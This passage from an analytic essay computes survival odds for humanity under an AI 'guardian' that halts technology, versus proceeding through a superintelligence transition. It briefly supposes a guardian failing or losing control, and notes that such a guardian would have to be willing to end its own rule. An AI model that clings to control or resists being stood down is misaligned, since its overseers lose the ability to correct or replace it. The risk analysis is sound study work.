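If the transition has a 75% chance of ending in disaster, as in the AI Futures Project's worked example, even a rather dangerous halt would be safer than the transition for more than a thousand years. With a 1% chance of disaster, the same halt would be safer for only a decade.

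We can't tell from the horizon which course gives humanity the longer expected future. Expected survival time is 1/h under the halt and (1 − p)/L with progress. At p = 1/6, progress gives the longer expected survival whenever L is less than five-sixths of h. For example, if h is one in 100,000 and L is one in a million, humanity can expect to survive 100,000 years under the halt and about 833,000 with progress. The halt still gives better odds of survival for the first 20,000 years.

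All of this assumes that the guardian already exists. If people still have to build it, and building it carries a risk g, the condition becomes

T < [ln(1 − g) − ln(1 − p)]/(h − L).

With g at 10% and p at one in six, the shorter of the two horizons above falls from 182 years to 77, and the longer from about 18,200 to 7,700. If g is as large as p, the halt never gives humanity better odds of survival. That is a serious possibility, since Muehlhauser and Salamon doubted that a safe guardian would be easier to build than any other safe superintelligence. But if humanity would build a superintelligence on either path, both paths include that risk, so the comparison depends on the dangers that come afterwards.

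### If the guardian fails and people survive

A guardian could fail without killing anyone. It might shut itself off, lose control of part of the world or obey an order to lift the halt. If nobody restored it, technology would start advancing again, and humanity would face the risky transition that the guardian had only postponed.

Let b be the hazard from everything except the guardian, so b = n + r. To survive in the long run, humanity has to avoid those other dangers until the guardian fails, then survive the failure, and then survive the transition. If the world after the transition is safe for good, the chance of all this is

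f/(f + b) × (1 − q) × (1 − p).

If b = 0.000001 and f = 0.0001, the guardian fails after about 10,000 years on average, with a 99% chance of failing before anything else destroys humanity. If half of such failures are fatal and p is still one in six, the long-run chance of survival is 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.833, or about 41%, compared with 83% if humanity had proceeded at once.

If the transition follows immediately after the guardian fails, humanity is more likely to be alive with the guardian than without it for about 3,300 years. After that it is less likely, because the chance that the guardian has already failed is too high.

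The long-run result improves if failures are rarely fatal or if the wait has made the transition safer. The table uses the same values of b and f as before.

| Chance that a failure is fatal | Later transition risk 1 in 6 | Later transition risk 5% | Later transition risk 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 47% | 49% |
| 10% | 74% | 85% | 88% |
| 1% | 82% | 93% | 97% |

Every figure in the first column must be below the 83% for proceeding at once, because if the transition is just as dangerous later as it is now, waiting can only add other risks. When waiting cuts the transition risk to 5%, the guardian improves humanity's long-run chances only if fewer than about 11% of its failures would be fatal. Even if waiting made the transition perfectly safe, the limit would be about 16%.

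The later transition might also be more dangerous than the present one. After thousands of years under a guardian, few people might know how to manage dangerous technology, and if the guardian broke down suddenly, they would have no time to learn. A guardian that planned its own departure could prepare people and leave when p was low.

The long-run chance of reaching permanent safety can be a misleading measure. If half of failures are fatal and p is one in six, that chance is 21% under a guardian that fails at a rate of one in a million a year, and 41% under one that fails a hundred times as often. The more reliable guardian scores lower because people remain exposed to the background hazard for longer before they reach the safe world beyond the transition. Yet they can expect to spend about 500,000 years under it, compared with about 9,900 under the other. A person who cares about the next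 hundred thousand years would want the more reliable one.

If people rebuilt the guardian after every failure, they would never face the transition, and the first formula for h would apply. With these numbers and safe rebuilding, h is 0.000051 and humanity can expect to last about 19,600 years. If each rebuilding carried a 10% risk, the expected survival time would fall to about 17,900 years.

### How long should a temporary halt last?

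Suppose people halt until time t, use the time to make the transition safer, and then proceed. The chance that humanity survives both the wait and the transition is

e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t)),

where p(t) is the transition risk at that time. Waiting a little longer multiplies the first factor by slightly less than 1 and the second by slightly more. The product rises as long as

−(dp/dt)/(1 − p) > h.

The left side is the yearly percentage gain in the chance of a successful transition, and the right side is the yearly percentage loss from waiting. If some hazard L remains after the transition, people face it on either path, so h − L should replace h. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) summarises a 2021 model with the same rule, in which the best moment is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard.

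If p is 20% and falls by 0.1 percentage points a year, the left side is 0.001/0.8, or 0.00125. Waiting another year is then worthwhile if the hazard during the halt is below 0.125% a year. At that rate of decline, p reaches zero after 200 years. If the hazard were 0.1% a year, waiting the full 200 years would raise humanity's chance of survival only from 80% to 82%. A guardian that kept the hazard at one in 100,000 a year would raise it to 99.8%.

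A guardian can therefore be valuable because it lets humanity wait at little risk. In the next table, p is assumed to start at 20% and halve every fifty years.

| Hazard during the halt | Best wait | Transition risk by then | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 a year | 79 years | 6.7% | 86.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 240 years | 0.7% | 96.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 a year | 406 years | 0.07% | 99.5% |

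The gain comes entirely from the falling transition risk. If the guardian stops safety research along with everything else, and nobody becomes wiser or better organised, p stays at 20%. The left side of the rule is then zero, below any positive hazard. Waiting 400 years at a hazard of one in 10,000 a year would lower the long-run chance of survival from 80% to 77%. So making a bare or policed freeze longer would not help unless the freeze allowed people to learn.

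In most of Gan's comparisons, learning also lowers the danger of pausing, because that danger comes from the AI that people are studying. A pause worth starting is then worth extending to the deadline. Under a guardian, some of the hazard would come from asteroids or from flaws in the guardian. Research on the transition wouldn't reduce that part, so waiting would eventually stop being worthwhile.

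Safety research may also slow down, as Bostrom expects once the early gains from studying the actual system run out. But even very slow progress could be worth waiting for under a reliable guardian. At p = 20% and an annual hazard of one in 100,000, waiting another year is worthwhile if p falls by more than 0.0008 percentage points in that time.

Bostrom has a similar result for individuals when medicine lowers their risk of dying while they wait. If people expected ageing to slow by 90% within five years, waiting through fifty years of additional safety research might carry no more risk of death than waiting ten years does today.

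The exact length of the wait often matters little. In the table's middle case, the best wait is 240 years, but stopping at 200, the limit on Goertzel's AI Nanny, would lower the chance of survival from 96.9% to only 96.8%. The limit would matter more if the transition risk halved every 200 years instead of every fifty. The best wait would then be about 570 years, and stopping at 200 would lower the chance from 92% to 88%.

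Nobody will know in advance how fast the risk is falling, so it might be better to base the handover on evidence than on a fixed date. Bostrom examines a model in which developers test a system repeatedly as they make it safer. The best policy is to launch early when the tests go well and wait when they go badly. The tests can reveal a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They also help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results, so a guardian that controlled the handover would have to be willing to end its own rule.

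### When nobody knows the hazard

The calculations so far treat h as known. Suppose instead that it is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.000001 a year, perhaps because we can't tell whether the guardian has a hidden flaw. Putting the average hazard, about 0.0005, into the survival formula then gives a survival probability that is far too low over long periods.

| Years | Chance of survival, averaging over the two cases | Chance of survival at the average hazard |
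|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 45% | practically 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 18% | practically 0 |

The correct method is to calculate the chance of survival in each case and then average the two. Humanity is almost certainly gone within 10,000 years if the hazard is high, but almost certainly survives that long if it is low. The mean survival time is about 500,000 years, whereas a constant hazard equal to the average of the two would give only about 2,000.

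Uncertainty doesn't make anyone safer. There is still a 50% chance that the guardian is flawed and that humanity has only about a thousand years left. But a long future is still quite likely, which the average hazard doesn't show.

Uncertainty also makes little difference in the near future. If proceeding at once carries a one-in-six risk followed by perfect safety, the correct calculation gives a crossover at about 405 years, compared with about 364 using the average hazard.

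People living under the guardian would also learn about the hazard from their own survival. After a thousand years without a catastrophe, the probability that the hazard is the lower one would rise from 50% to 73%. If they could inspect the guardian and find the flaw, they might be able to repair the guardian or lift the halt in time.

The average hazard would be the right number to use if the hazard kept changing, rather than being fixed but unknown. For example, if it were known to alternate between the two values every century, cumulative risk would build up at the average rate, and humanity would almost certainly be gone within 10,000 years.

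Sotos warns that replacing a single value of P with a spread of values around the same mean shortens a civilisation's life. This is true when the spread reflects differences between people in the same world, since the most dangerous person could be enough to end the civilisation. His extreme example is someone who learns the technology in order to use it. But uncertainty about a rate that everyone shares raises the calculated chance of long survival.

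*When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, a study of nuclear risk and the lifetimes of civilisations, first puts central estimates into a formula for the hazard, based on nuclear close calls and the chance that one escalates. It then draws many possible values for the uncertain inputs and combines the results. Its catalogue contains only eight qualifying incidents, so the results depend heavily on the starting assumptions. The paper presents them as plausible bounds under those assumptions rather than as forecasts.

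### The missing measurements

The natural hazard n is the only input to these calculations with a long record behind it, and that record gives only an upper bound. For the residual hazard r, Sotos's count of authors is a rough guide to how many people could cause a catastrophe, but there is no data on how many attempts a guardian would stop.

The transition risk p is a matter of judgement. So is the speed at which waiting would reduce it, because nobody has measured how much hazard a year of safety research removes. Expert opinion is a weak substitute for measurement, because the forecasts Clancy uses differ widely on extinction.

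The later hazard L is equally uncertain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question how the world could reach a state with no significant yearly risk of human extinction. It also raises the question of how little intervention in other countries would keep the world stable. The answer would help determine how intrusive a guardian had to be.

The guardian's failure rate f and the share q of failures that would be fatal are the hardest quantities to measure, since no guardian has ever existed. Developers could test smaller systems for faults or simulate a guardian, but neither would show how a guardian would behave once it controlled the world. If a real guardian had a constant failure rate and never failed, people would have to watch it for about 3,000 years to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000 a year, and about 30,000 years to be equally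 confident that it was below one in 10,000.
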